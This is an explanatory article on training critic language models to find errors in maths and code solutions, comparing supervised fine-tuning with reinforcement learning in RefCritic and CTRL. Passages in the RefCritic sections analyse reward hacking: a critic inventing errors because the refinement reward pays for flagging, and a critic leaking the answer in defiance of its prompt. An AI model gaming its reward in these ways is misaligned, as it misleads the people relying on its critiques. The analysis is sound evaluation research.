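# Can language models trained by reinforcement learning to critique solutions really find errors, and why does supervised training of critics often fail?

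## What a critic model does and how its work is scored

A critic is a language model that reads a solution written by another model, the generator, decides whether the solution is right, and explains any errors it finds. In many set-ups the generator then uses the critique to revise its work, a step called refinement. The experiments mostly use mathematics or programming problems, because a computer can check the critic's verdict by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the program against tests.

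A correct verdict is weak evidence that the critic found the error. Only two verdicts are possible, so a critic can guess the correct one. It can also reach it by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. In either case, the critique may still identify a correct step as the error. This may not matter much to someone who only wants to filter out bad answers, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to repair the solution, or who has to rely on the critic's reasons because they can't check the solution themselves.

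### Four abilities in one critique

A short worked solution helps to separate the things a critic can get right. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, give one by Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. The problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. In condensed form, with the steps numbered from 0, the solution runs:

- Step 0: The cosine repeats every 360°.
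- Step 1: 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: Since cos θ = cos (180° − θ), cos 208° = cos (−28°).
- Step 3: The cosine is an even function, so cos (−28°) = cos 28°.

That would make n equal to 28, but the right answer is 152. The mistake is in step 2, where the solution drops the minus sign from the identity cos (180° − θ) = −cos θ.

The first ability is giving a verdict, which here is "wrong". A critic can reach that verdict without reading any of the steps. Since cos 568° is negative and cos 28° is positive, 28 cannot be the answer.

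Error localisation means naming the first wrong step in a solution, which is step 2 in this example. Suppose a critic writes that the solution is wrong because step 3 treats the cosine as an even function. The verdict is correct, but the cosine is an even function, so the critic has reported an invented error. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first wrong step because later steps are hard to judge. If a solution has x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows can be valid and still not lead to the right answer.

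A critic can identify the right step but give a false reason, for example by pointing to step 2 and claiming that 180 − 208 isn't −28. In a critique that Zheng and colleagues also print, QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, explains the error in this solution correctly. It tries θ = 30°, finds that cos 150° and cos 30° have opposite signs, and writes out the identity with its minus sign.

Finally, a critique can give useful advice. "Use cos θ = cos (360° − θ) instead" leads from 208° to 152°, which lies in the allowed range, while "Review your trigonometric identities" is sound advice but not much help. A critique may also lead to a correct answer without showing any understanding of the error. If it merely tells the generator to start again, the generator may succeed simply because it gets a second try.

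Critics usually write all of this as one text. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic of computer programs to produce an analysis, then suggestions for improvement, then a one-word judgement. A script can check the judgement, but checking the analysis takes a reader who understands the program. This difference in effort largely explains which signals researchers have used for training.

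### Why anyone trains critics

Checking long solutions by hand is slow even for experts. To build their test, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and gave them the reference solutions, because the annotators hesitated over the harder problems without them. Three experts marked each solution, and up to two more joined when the first three disagreed. The team still discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed on where the first error was.

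The simpler alternative was to have the model check itself, but early results were poor. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models solve a problem, review their answer, and then answer again using the review. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 75.1% and then to 74.7%.

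Other groups had reported gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to the use of known answers. The experimenters stopped the loop as soon as the model was right, so it could not turn a correct solution into a wrong one. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3%. Huang and colleagues found that without it, models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. The models date from 2023, so the numbers are out of date, and the GPT-4 figures rest on 200 questions. But the diagnosis suggested training a model specifically to judge and explain.

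### Imitation and reinforcement

The older way to train a critic is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example texts, here critiques. People rarely write enough examples, so researchers often use rejection sampling, in which they have a stronger model write many critiques and keep only those that pass a check. The check is usually whether the verdict was correct. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, collected about 10,000 critiques of mathematical solutions this way. They also discarded critiques that broke the required format or risked giving away the answer.

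Rules like these don't test a critique's reasoning. A critique that wrongly blames step 3 for the error in the cosine solution would pass, and the model being trained would learn to imitate it word for word, just as it would a sound one. Tang and colleagues argue that critics trained this way become superficial.

In reinforcement learning, the critic writes critiques, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The two main scores here are a judgement reward, given when the critic's verdict is correct, and a refinement reward, given when the generator's revised solution is correct.

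Several of the critic experiments use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for training models to solve mathematics problems. The critic writes a group of critiques of the same solution. Each gets a reward r, and its advantage A is the reward measured against the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

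Training then makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how much each update can change these probabilities, and a penalty discourages large departures from a reference version of the model.

Suppose a critic writes four critiques of the cosine solution. Critique A identifies the false identity in step 2. Critique B calls the solution wrong but places the error in step 3. Critiques C and D call it correct. The generator reaches 152 only when given critique A.

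| Critique | Judgement reward | Advantage | Refinement reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong, false identity in step 2 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B: wrong, blames step 3 | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C: correct | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D: correct | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the judgement reward, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and B get the same advantage. With the refinement reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, and only A gets a positive advantage. When all four critiques earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that solution. Xie and colleagues point out that this concentrates training on cases where the quality of the critique makes a difference. Groups are larger in practice. Xie's and Tang's teams both used eight critiques per solution, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question.

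So switching from imitation to reinforcement learning does not by itself mean that anyone checks the critic's reasons, but it does change the training in other ways. *DeepSeekMath* points out that fine-tuning on filtered outputs never penalises the wrong ones and reinforces all the correct ones equally, whereas GRPO also makes bad outputs less likely. The critic also learns from critiques it has just written, including their mistakes, rather than from the fixed collection used in SFT. This plausibly favours sound reasoning indirectly, because over thousands of solutions a critic that really finds errors will give the correct verdict, and so be rewarded, more often than one that blames steps at random. How well this works depends on whether there is an easier way to get the reward.

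The basic form of GRPO also gives every token of an output, roughly every word, the same advantage. Rewarding a critique that reports one real error and two invented ones therefore makes all three reports more likely.

*DeepSeekMath* also reports that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of the model's majority vote over many samples, but not the chance that at least one of those samples was right. Shao's team took this to mean that training had made correct answers more frequent without giving the model much new ability. The experiment tested problem solving with a 7-billion-parameter model from early 2024, so the result may not hold for critics. Still, reinforcement learning may improve a critic only by making it write more often the kind of critique it could already write occasionally.

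### What a critique is worth to the generator

Refinement can do harm, because a generator may "fix" a solution that was right. Xie and colleagues describe the process with three numbers: p_init is the share of solutions that are right at the start, p_cc is the chance that a correct solution stays correct after revision, and p_cw is the chance that a wrong one becomes correct. After one round of critique and revision,

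new accuracy = p_init × p_cc + (1 − p_init) × p_cw

The first term is the share of solutions that were correct and stayed correct, and the second is the share that were wrong and that the generator corrected. Xie and colleagues simulated a generator that is right 10% of the time, paired with either a weak critic (p_cc = 0.7, p_cw = 0.15) or a strong one (p_cc = 0.9, p_cw = 0.3). With the weak critic, accuracy rises from 10% to 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.205, or 20.5%. With the strong critic, it rises to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36, or 36%.

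If the generator is right 90% of the time, accuracy drops to 64.5% with the same weak critic and to 84% with the strong one, because there are far more right solutions to spoil than wrong ones to repair. By the formula, the weak critic stops raising accuracy once the generator is right a third of the time, and the strong one once it is right 75% of the time. GPT-4 started at 95.5% in the self-correction experiment. At that level, wrongly changing even a small share of the correct answers lowers accuracy more than repairs can raise it.

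Repeated rounds also converge to those break-even points. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if p_cc and p_cw stay constant, accuracy converges to p_cw / (1 − p_cc + p_cw), whatever the starting accuracy. The strong critic would raise the 10% generator to 36%, then to about 52%, and eventually level off at 75%. The paper's predicted curves closely matched five rounds of real self-correction across a range of models and tasks. However, those models only saw the question again and had no separate critic, so applying the ceiling to critics is an extrapolation.

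That way of prompting also shows how much a generator can repair with no critique at all. An earlier paper, *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), states the same one-round formula under other names and measures its terms for eleven models. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B-Instruct kept 91.7% of its correct answers and repaired 44.9% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 71.0% to 78.1%. Nobody had told the model where its error was, or even that there was one. A high repair rate after a critique therefore doesn't prove that the critic found anything, and it should be compared with the repair rate after a second attempt without a critique.

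Prompting alone mostly improves one term while worsening the other. When Yang's team prompted the same Llama model to be more critical, the share of wrong answers that it repaired rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, averaged over three tests, but the share of correct answers that it kept fell from 90.9% to 67.8%. A prompt that encouraged confidence had the opposite effect. A good critic has to improve one term without worsening the other. In Tang and colleagues' set-up, the generator revises only the solutions that the critic has called wrong, so an accurate verdict protects the correct solutions, but repairing a wrong one also requires advice that the generator can use.

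### Why verdicts need a fairer score

Judgement accuracy, the share of a critic's verdicts that are correct, is a misleading score when most solutions are right or most are wrong. Tang and colleagues tested critics on AIME25, the 2025 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Their generator, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, gets about 14% of these right, so a critic that always answered "wrong" would score about 86%. A critic that caught 80% of the wrong solutions and accepted 80% of the right ones would score only 80%, even though it can tell right solutions from wrong ones and the first critic can't.

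ProcessBench, the test that Zheng and colleagues built from their annotated solutions, guards against this. It has 3,400 cases, which range from grade-school to olympiad problems, with solutions by twelve open models. The critic must give the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is sound. On solutions with an error, a bare verdict of "wrong" earns nothing; the step has to match the one the experts marked. Zheng and colleagues compute one accuracy for the solutions with an error, a, and another for the solutions without one, b, and combine them in a harmonic mean that they call the F1 score:

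F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, so a critic that always gives the same answer scores zero. Some real models come close to this. On the GSM8K part, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct cleared 100.0% of the sound solutions but located only 7.7% of the errors, for an F1 of 14.3. An ordinary average would have been almost 54. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the opposite problem. It located 44.4% of the errors but cleared only 6.2% of the sound solutions, for an F1 of 10.9. QwQ-32B-Preview located 81.6% of the errors and cleared 95.3% of the sound solutions, for an F1 of 88.0. The same test also works for process reward models, which score each step and need not write an explanation.

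ProcessBench scores only where a critic locates an error, not its explanation or advice, so a critic that names step 2 for a false reason gets full marks. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that some labels may be wrong on the olympiad problems, and that the solutions they discarded may have been particularly hard ones.

Their annotators also found a problem for training, which is that some solutions reach the right final answer through a wrong step. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found such a step in 3.5% of those from GSM8K, 18.8% from the harder MATH set, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH, another olympiad-level collection. Tang and colleagues' judgement reward, like many others, counts a solution as correct when its final answer is correct. A critic that finds the real error in one of these solutions and calls the solution wrong therefore gets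 no judgement reward, while a critic that misses the error and calls the solution correct gets the full amount. This will be rare on grade-school problems, but on olympiad problems it could affect about half of the solutions that the reward treats as correct, at least when they come from the 2024 models that Zheng's team used.

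## RefCritic: supervised critics with accurate verdicts and unhelpful advice

In July 2025, Tang and colleagues reported a direct test of supervised training. They fine-tuned two 14-billion-parameter critics on about 10,000 filtered critiques written by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. One critic started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. The other started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (R1-Qwen-14B), which DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length before answering. The critics judged solutions to the AIME 2025 problems, and the generator revised any that its critic marked wrong.

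| Critic | Judgement accuracy before SFT | Judgement accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after refinement, before SFT | Accuracy after refinement, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.8% | 80.6% | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 71.5% | 78.9% | 52.1% | 51.4% |

The Qwen critic's verdicts improved by almost 29 points, but the revised solutions improved by only half a point. The reasoning critic's verdicts also improved, but the revised solutions got slightly worse.

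The Qwen critic's 80.6% is less impressive than it looks, because a critic that always answered "wrong" would score 85.6% on a natural mix of Qwen2.5-14B's solutions. Tang and colleagues balanced their training data, keeping at most one right and one wrong solution per problem, but they describe drawing the test solutions at random from a pool and don't mention balancing them. The Qwen critic may therefore have learned mainly to answer "wrong" more often. The reasoning critic's score is easier to trust, because R1-Qwen-14B gets 49.1% of the problems right, so always answering "wrong" would score only about 51%.

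The gap between verdicts and repairs remains despite this doubt. If the test set had the natural mix of right and wrong solutions, the Qwen critic must have flagged at least 77% of the wrong ones to reach 80.6% accuracy, even if it accepted every right one. If the set was balanced, the minimum is 61%. In either case, the generator retried most of its failures with a critique and finished 0.6 points above its unaided score.

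The evidence is weaker for the reasoning critic, R1-Qwen-14B. In the paper's main results, supervised training raises the score after refinement from 50.0% to 51.3%, but in the other table it lowers the score from 52.1% to 51.4%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and these results show only that supervised training made little difference.

### How well the evidence supports the diagnosis

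Tang and colleagues concluded that the supervised critics often reached the right verdict through flawed reasoning, gave vague advice, and wrote too little, usually under 500 tokens. They measured the verdicts, the revised answers and the critiques' length. They observed the flawed reasoning and vague advice by reading critiques, and don't report how often either occurred.

Length can't be the whole explanation. The reasoning critic's output already averaged about 3,000 tokens when reinforcement learning began, yet its supervised version hardly helped the generator either.

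Researchers can count how often a critic reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) does something close to this for reward models, which score answers to help train other models. It introduces rationale consistency, a measure of how well a judge's reasons agree with those of human judges. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini picked the better answer about equally often, but their reasons differed fundamentally. This supports Tang's suspicion in general, though the judges were comparing answers, not looking for a wrong step in a proof.

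A flat refinement score could also be partly due to the generator. *Feedback Friction* (2025) documents models that fail to make full use of outside feedback, and its experiments rule out model confidence, data familiarity and reasoning complexity as explanations. Some of the AIME problems may also be too hard for Qwen2.5-14B regardless of feedback. But the same generator did noticeably better with the critics that Tang's team trained next, so better feedback could fix at least some of its failures.

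### The two rewards

After the supervised stage, the team trained both critics with GRPO on solutions to problems from a pool of about 120,000. They had removed problems that a smaller reasoning model solved in all or none of eight attempts. This makes it more likely that a good critique can change the result, since a critic can't learn to give useful advice from problems that no advice would help solve.

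The reward for a critique has two parts:

R = R_judge + λ × R_refine

R_judge is the judgement reward, either 1 or 0. R_refine applies when the solution is wrong and the critic has flagged it. The generator then writes eight revisions using the critique, and R_refine is the share that reach the right answer. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much R_refine counts.

In the cosine solution, n should be 152. With λ = 1, a critique that labels the solution wrong gets a reward of 1 + 3/8 = 1.375 if three of the eight revisions reach 152, and 1 if none do. A critique that accepts the solution gets 0.

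The second part, the refinement reward, matters most once the critic's verdicts are mostly accurate. When all eight critiques in a group have the correct verdict, "wrong", only this reward can still distinguish them, based on how well their advice worked.

But it does so with a lot of noise. If a critique's true success rate is 3/8, the share measured over eight revisions has a standard deviation of about 0.17, so two equally good critiques could easily score 2/8 and 4/8. Because GRPO divides by the spread within the group, luck alone can produce large advantages when all the verdicts agree. The luck should average out over many solutions, but this takes a lot of training.

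The revisions also take a lot of computation, since eight critiques with eight revisions each come to as many as 64 revisions for one solution. To reduce this, Tang's team trained with λ = 0 and no revisions for the first 600 steps, then with λ = 1 for another 300.

### What the second reward does to an unsure critic

The refinement reward also changes which verdict pays best when the critic is in doubt. Let p be the chance that the solution is wrong, as far as the critic can tell, and let r be the share of revisions that would succeed if it is wrong and the critic says so. With λ = 1, the expected rewards are:

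- for calling the solution wrong: p × (1 + r)
- for calling it right: 1 − p

Calling it wrong pays better when p(1 + r) > 1 − p, which rearranges to

p > 1 / (2 + r)

With the judgement reward alone, the critic does best by flagging a solution when the chance of an error is above 50%. When successful revisions are also rewarded, that threshold falls to about 42% if 3/8 of revisions succeed and to 33% if all of them do. At the 3/8 success rate, a critic that sees a 45% chance of an error would expect a reward of 0.55 for accepting the solution and about 0.62 for flagging it, so it does better by reporting an error even though the solution is more likely to be right than wrong.

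How much this matters depends on r. A critic that is unsure whether a solution has an error will usually be unsure where the error is, so its advice will seldom work. That keeps r low and the threshold near 50%. But some generators can repair a solution when simply told to look again. For these generators, r is high even when the advice is empty, and the reward favours inventing errors.

Overflagging does little harm on AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5-14B has few correct solutions for a critic to flag by mistake, and it may even make the critic look better. But R1-Qwen-14B is right 67.6% of the time on AIME 2024 and 77.7% of the time on OlympiadBench, and the refinement reward brought no gain there.

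### How much each stage added

Tang and colleagues' main result is that their finished critics, called RefCritic, raise accuracy on AIME 2025 by 6.8 points for Qwen2.5-14B and 7.2 for R1-Qwen-14B. For the Qwen critic, they also ran a control in which the last stage continued with the judgement reward alone. This separates the effect of the refinement reward from the effect of longer training.

| Qwen2.5-14B: accuracy in % | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
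|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, no critic | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Supervised critic | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Then judgement reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Then more training on the judgement reward | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Or then both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

Of the 6.8-point gain on AIME 2025, supervised training accounts for 0.6 points, the first stage with the judgement reward for 3.5, further training on that reward for 1.1, and the refinement reward for the remaining 1.6. The refinement reward added 1.3 points on AIME 2024 and 2.1 on OlympiadBench. On all three tests, about 70% of the total gain came from the judgement reward, which does not depend on the advice.

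Rewarding only the verdict made the critiques considerably more useful. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of the paper, that critics give bad advice because good advice isn't rewarded. The most likely explanation is that a critic that has to check the steps to get its verdicts right can also give the generator useful information about those steps.

That link may not hold everywhere. When *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* used GRPO to train judges only on whether they picked the better answer, rationale consistency declined. Also requiring a correct rationale reversed the decline and raised consistency from 25% to 37%. A judge of chatbot answers may have easier cues to rely on, such as length or tone, than a critic of olympiad solutions.

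The refinement reward helped the reasoning critic even less. Accuracy after refinement rose from 55.1% to 56.3% on AIME 2025, but fell from 73.5% to 72.8% on AIME 2024 and from 80.4% to 80.3% on OlympiadBench. The team ran no control for the effect of longer training on this critic, so even the 1.2-point gain on AIME 2025 may be partly due to the extra steps.

Differences this small need to be interpreted carefully. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that single-run scores on small tests like AIME have a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across random seeds. Tang's team avoided most of this variation by sampling 128 solutions per AIME problem and averaging over 1,000 random draws. Averaging does make scores more repeatable. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran R1-Qwen-14B on AIME 2025 with 64 samples per problem and got 52.0%,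 then 51.9% on a repeat. But their score is almost three points above the 49.1% that Tang's team report for the same model on the same problems. Zhu and colleagues showed that details such as the dataset version can shift a score by up to 3.9 points.

Comparisons within one paper should hold most of these details fixed. Even so, the two figures for R1-Qwen-14B as its own critic differ by 2.1 points, which gives a fair idea of how much a result can vary within a paper. The 3.5-point gain from the judgement reward looks solid, especially since the gains on the other two tests are larger. The refinement reward's 1.6-point gain would mean little alone, but it is believable because the Qwen critic gained on all three tests, and also gained on all three when the team used both rewards from the start (19.5% against 18.5% on AIME 2025).

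### Whether the critics found more errors

Most wrong solutions stayed wrong even with the best critic. A rise from 14.4% to 21.2% means that the generator fixed about 8 of every 100 wrong solutions, net of any right solutions it made wrong. For R1-Qwen-14B, the figure is about 14 in 100.

That subtraction doesn't separate the effect of better advice from the effect of fewer false alarms. A critic that flags fewer correct solutions as wrong spares them needless revision, which raises final accuracy even if its advice is no better. Reporting separately how many correct solutions stayed correct and how many wrong ones the generator repaired, as Xie and colleagues' formula does, would show how much of the gain comes from fewer false alarms. They can't explain the whole gain for Qwen2.5-14B on AIME 2025, where final accuracy is 21.2%, because keeping every correct solution without repairing any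 wrong ones would give only 14.4%.

The second attempt itself might also explain the improvement. That explanation seems weak here, because the generator also got a second attempt at most of its wrong solutions with the supervised critic, with almost no benefit. But Tang's team did not run the obvious control, which is revision without a critique.

Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, compared revision with and without a critique on five tasks, from meeting planning to story writing. Revision with a critic of only 0.6 billion parameters beat revision without a critique on every task, by about 8 points on logic puzzles and 9 to 11 on making programs faster. Using larger critics, up to 32 billion parameters, changed the results by at most 9 points on any task, while changing the size of the revising model changed them by as much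 as 50.

One of their examples shows how this can happen. A proposed schedule had two faults: one meeting was too short, and another fell outside the person's free time. The small critic found only the first fault, but its critique was still useful. The large critic found both. If this carries over to mathematics, which they did not test, the success of a revision is a rather imprecise measure of the critique's quality.

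Two papers from 2026 suggest that an improved answer is not enough to show that a critique was good. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) warns that selecting critiques by the correctness of the revised answer can let through vague or irrelevant ones that did not contribute to the improvement, so it also checks critiques against a rubric. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards a critique only if it identifies a real weakness, the generator acts on it, and the targeted aspect improves. RefCritic's reward includes only the last of these conditions, improvement, which it measures by the final answer.

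A critic can also earn the refinement reward without finding any error, by solving the problem and telling the generator the answer. The prompt instructs the critic not to solve the problem or reveal any answer, but neither reward depends on whether the critic obeys. A critique that included the answer, 152, would therefore probably score very well.

During reinforcement learning, the Qwen critic's average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500, and the reasoning critic's from 3,000 to 8,000. Tang and colleagues interpret this growth as a sign that the critiques became more detailed. The critics may have written more because they were checking every step, or because they were solving the problem afresh and comparing answers. ProcessBench provides better evidence that they found errors, because it required them to locate the first wrong step. They scored well on it, as a later section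 describes.

### Filtering, other subjects and stronger models

The critics can also filter solutions. The generator writes many solutions to a problem, the critic discards those it judges wrong, and the most common answer among the rest becomes the final answer. This tests the critic's judgement alone, because its advice plays no part.

With 64 solutions per problem on AIME 2025, RefCritic raised R1-Qwen-14B's score from 62.0% under a plain majority vote to 68.1%, a gain of almost two problems. The supervised critic reached only 62.8%, although its verdicts had looked good. The judgement reward accounts for most of the difference, since the critic trained on it reached 67.1% before the refinement reward was added. For Qwen2.5-14B, the improvement was small, from 23.3% to 24.4%, and the critic trained on the judgement reward alone did worse than the plain vote, at 22.4%.

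Results on AIME 2024 are almost the opposite. RefCritic raised Qwen2.5-14B from 16.6% to 26.6%, but the supervised critic already reached 23.9%. For R1-Qwen-14B, the supervised critic scored slightly higher than the final one, 83.1% against 82.5%. Each test has only 30 problems, so it would be unwise to try to explain these reversals, but they show that supervised critics are sometimes good enough for filtering solutions.

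The refinement gains also look smaller when compared with voting. For R1-Qwen-14B on AIME 2025, one solution followed by one critique and one revision gives 56.3%, while a plain vote over eight solutions, without a critic, gives 61.6%. The vote uses more solutions, but each RefCritic critique is about 8,000 tokens long, so the two methods are closer in compute than in number of solutions.

Tang's team trained the critics only on mathematics but also tested them on programming problems from LiveCodeBench and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The table of these results must list the two critics under the wrong generators, because in the text the team credits the reasoning critic with a gain of 3.1 points on code, which matches the rows for R1-Qwen-14B.

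On that reading, accuracy on code rose from 51.0% to 54.1% for R1-Qwen-14B and from 18.9% to 22.9% for Qwen2.5-14B. But the untrained models acting as their own critics reached 52.4% and 20.9%, so training the critic added only about two points in each case.

On the science questions, revision raised R1-Qwen-14B's score by 0.6 points, or about one question. Filtering helped more, raising its voting accuracy from 61.6% to 65.1%, or about seven questions. This vote is over 16 solutions according to the table, but 64 according to the text.

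The Qwen half of the science results is hard to use. Tang's team report a starting score of 19.5% for Qwen2.5-14B, but random guessing among the four options would score 25%, according to *SOD* (2026), a paper on small language models. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model 45.5% on GPQA. A fault in the prompt or in how answers were extracted seems more likely than a model that does worse than chance. The starting score of 58.7% for R1-Qwen-14B is much closer to the 61.3% that Zhu and colleagues measured. They always listed the correct option first, which tends to raise scores.

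Finally, Tang and colleagues used the 14-billion-parameter reasoning critic to filter solutions by larger models on AIME 2025. With 32 solutions per problem from QwQ, a strong open reasoning model, using the critic scored 1.5 points higher than a plain vote and 1.1 points higher than having QwQ judge its own solutions. They report similar results for Qwen2.5-72B and for a 32-billion-parameter relative of R1-Qwen-14B. A smaller critic that can judge a stronger model's work would be valuable, but 1.5 points is less than half a problem. The critic also only filtered the solutions, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could have explained to the stronger model where it went wrong.

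## CTRL: rewarding a critic when the code gets fixed

Most of RefCritic's gain came from the judgement reward. In February 2025, five months before RefCritic, Xie and colleagues trained a critic on the refinement reward alone. Their method, CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning), works on programming problems, where unit tests check whether a program is correct by running it on set inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones.

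The critic and the generator both start as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, and training changes only the critic. A critique gets a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. The critic sees no test results during this stage or in later use, so it has to work from the code.

The reward also applies when the first program was right, in which case the critique earns 1 if the revised program is still right. RefCritic relies on its judgement reward to discourage false alarms, whereas in CTRL a false alarm lowers the critic's reward only when it leads the generator to break the program. *Critique-RL* (2025) later re-ran CTRL and chose to reward the verdict first and the revised answer second.

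### Critiques written with the answers in view

Training began with a supervised stage on 18,820 problems from TACO, a collection of competitive programming problems. The model wrote one program per problem, a sandbox ran it against the tests, and the same model then wrote a critique with the help of a hint. The hint depended on the result:

- If the program passed every test, the hint recommended brief positive feedback.
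- If it failed every test, the hint recommended asking for a fresh start.
- If it passed some tests, the hint gave a failing input, the expected output and the actual output.
- If it crashed, the hint gave the code and the error message.

The team prompted the model not to mention the hint and threw out critiques that did. The critic then learned to write the remaining critiques from the problem and the program alone.

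Critiques written with the hints raised the generator's score on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, from 7.88% to 11.76%, while raw test results raised it only to 8.97%. The critiques helped more partly because the hints reveal which programs are already right, much as the known answers did in the older self-correction experiments. The supervised critic had to imitate these critiques without seeing the hints, a problem that a later section discusses.

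The second stage used GRPO, with four programs per problem. Each critique got a single revision instead of RefCritic's eight, so the reward was noisier. For a critique that leads to a correct revision three times in eight, the reward's standard deviation is about 0.48, against 0.17 in RefCritic. CTRL also capped critiques at 768 tokens, while RefCritic's critics ended up writing thousands, so CTRL's critic could not have learned to reason at length before giving an opinion.

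Xie and colleagues first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older algorithm that trains a second network, the value network, to predict the reward. Comparing the predicted reward with the actual one helps the algorithm work out which parts of the text deserve credit. The predictions were unstable, and the team's explanation is that a critique's value depends on accuracy, completeness and constructiveness together, so the network couldn't learn which part had earned the reward. Prediction was probably also harder because another model had to write a whole program before any reward arrived. GRPO avoids these unstable predictions because it has no value network.

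### Programs fixed and programs broken

The CodeContests results separate the two effects that RefCritic's scores combined. One of the critics below had test results, and the others worked from the code alone.

| Feedback to the generator | Solved | Wrong programs fixed (points) | Right programs broken (points) | Share of right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.36% | 2.30 | 1.82 | 23% |
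| Untrained critic with test results | 11.76% | 3.88 | 0.00 | 0% |
| GPT-4o as critic | 10.67% | 4.85 | 2.06 | 26% |
| Supervised critic | 8.36% | 3.52 | 3.03 | 38% |
| Reinforced critic | 11.76% | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11% |

Xie and colleagues describe the fixed figures as shares of the initially wrong programs and the broken figures as shares of the initially right ones, but the totals add up only if both are shares of all problems: 7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76. The last column gives the broken programs as a share of those that were right at the start, for example 3.03 / 7.88 = 38%.

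The percentages fit five runs over the 165 problems in the CodeContests test set, or 825 programs, 65 of them correct at the first attempt. The generator fixed 29 programs and broke 25 correct ones with the supervised critic, and fixed 39 and broke 7 with the reinforced critic. Reinforcement learning produced 28 more correct programs than supervised training, 18 of them because the generator broke fewer correct programs.

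The drop from 25 broken programs to 7 is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise from 29 fixed programs to 39 could much more easily be due to chance, particularly because the five runs repeat the same problems. The reinforced critic also differed from GPT-4o, OpenAI's much larger general model, mainly in breaking fewer programs. GPT-4o's critiques fixed 40 programs, one more than the reinforced critic's, but broke 17.

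Supervised training did help the critic fix more programs, but it also made it break more. The untrained critic fixed 19 programs and broke 15, while the supervised critic fixed 29 and broke 25, so the net gain was four in both cases. If the generator had known which programs to leave alone, the supervised critic would have looked clearly better. Even the best critic left about 95% of the wrong programs wrong.

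### Did supervised training improve the verdicts?

The critic's verdicts did improve on the team's own measure, which gives an F1 score for each class of program, passing and failing. This F1 differs from ProcessBench's. For passing programs, it combines the share of the critic's "correct" verdicts that are right with the share of passing programs that the critic approves. The score for failing programs is calculated in the equivalent way. The macro F1, the average of the two scores, was 61.2 for the untrained critic, 68.6 after supervised training and 69.1 after reinforcement learning. Supervised training therefore brought nearly all the improvement in judgement, but it brought no net improvement in the programs.

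Xie and colleagues must have swapped the column headings for the scores on passing and failing programs. They list the supervised critic at 95.5 on passing programs and 41.3 on failing ones. But only 7.88% of programs pass, so a score of 95.5 on those would mean the critic misjudged fewer than 1% of all programs, and its score on failing programs would then have to be above 99.

With the headings swapped, we can work back to the verdicts themselves, assuming the team scored them on programs with the same pass rate.

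| Critic | Macro F1 | Right programs approved | Wrong programs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.2 | 66% | 19% |
| Supervised | 68.6 | 37% | 4% |
| Reinforced | 69.1 | 63% | 10% |

The supervised critic had become much harsher. It caught more wrong programs but also rejected nearly two thirds of the right ones. This raised its macro F1 because most programs were wrong. If right and wrong programs are given equal weight, accuracy is 74% for the untrained critic, 67% for the supervised one and 76% for the reinforced one, so supervised training made the verdicts worse on that measure. The supervised critic probably became harsher because most of the critiques it imitated rejected the program, since most attempts at problems this hard fail. Tang's Qwen critic may have become harsher in the same way.

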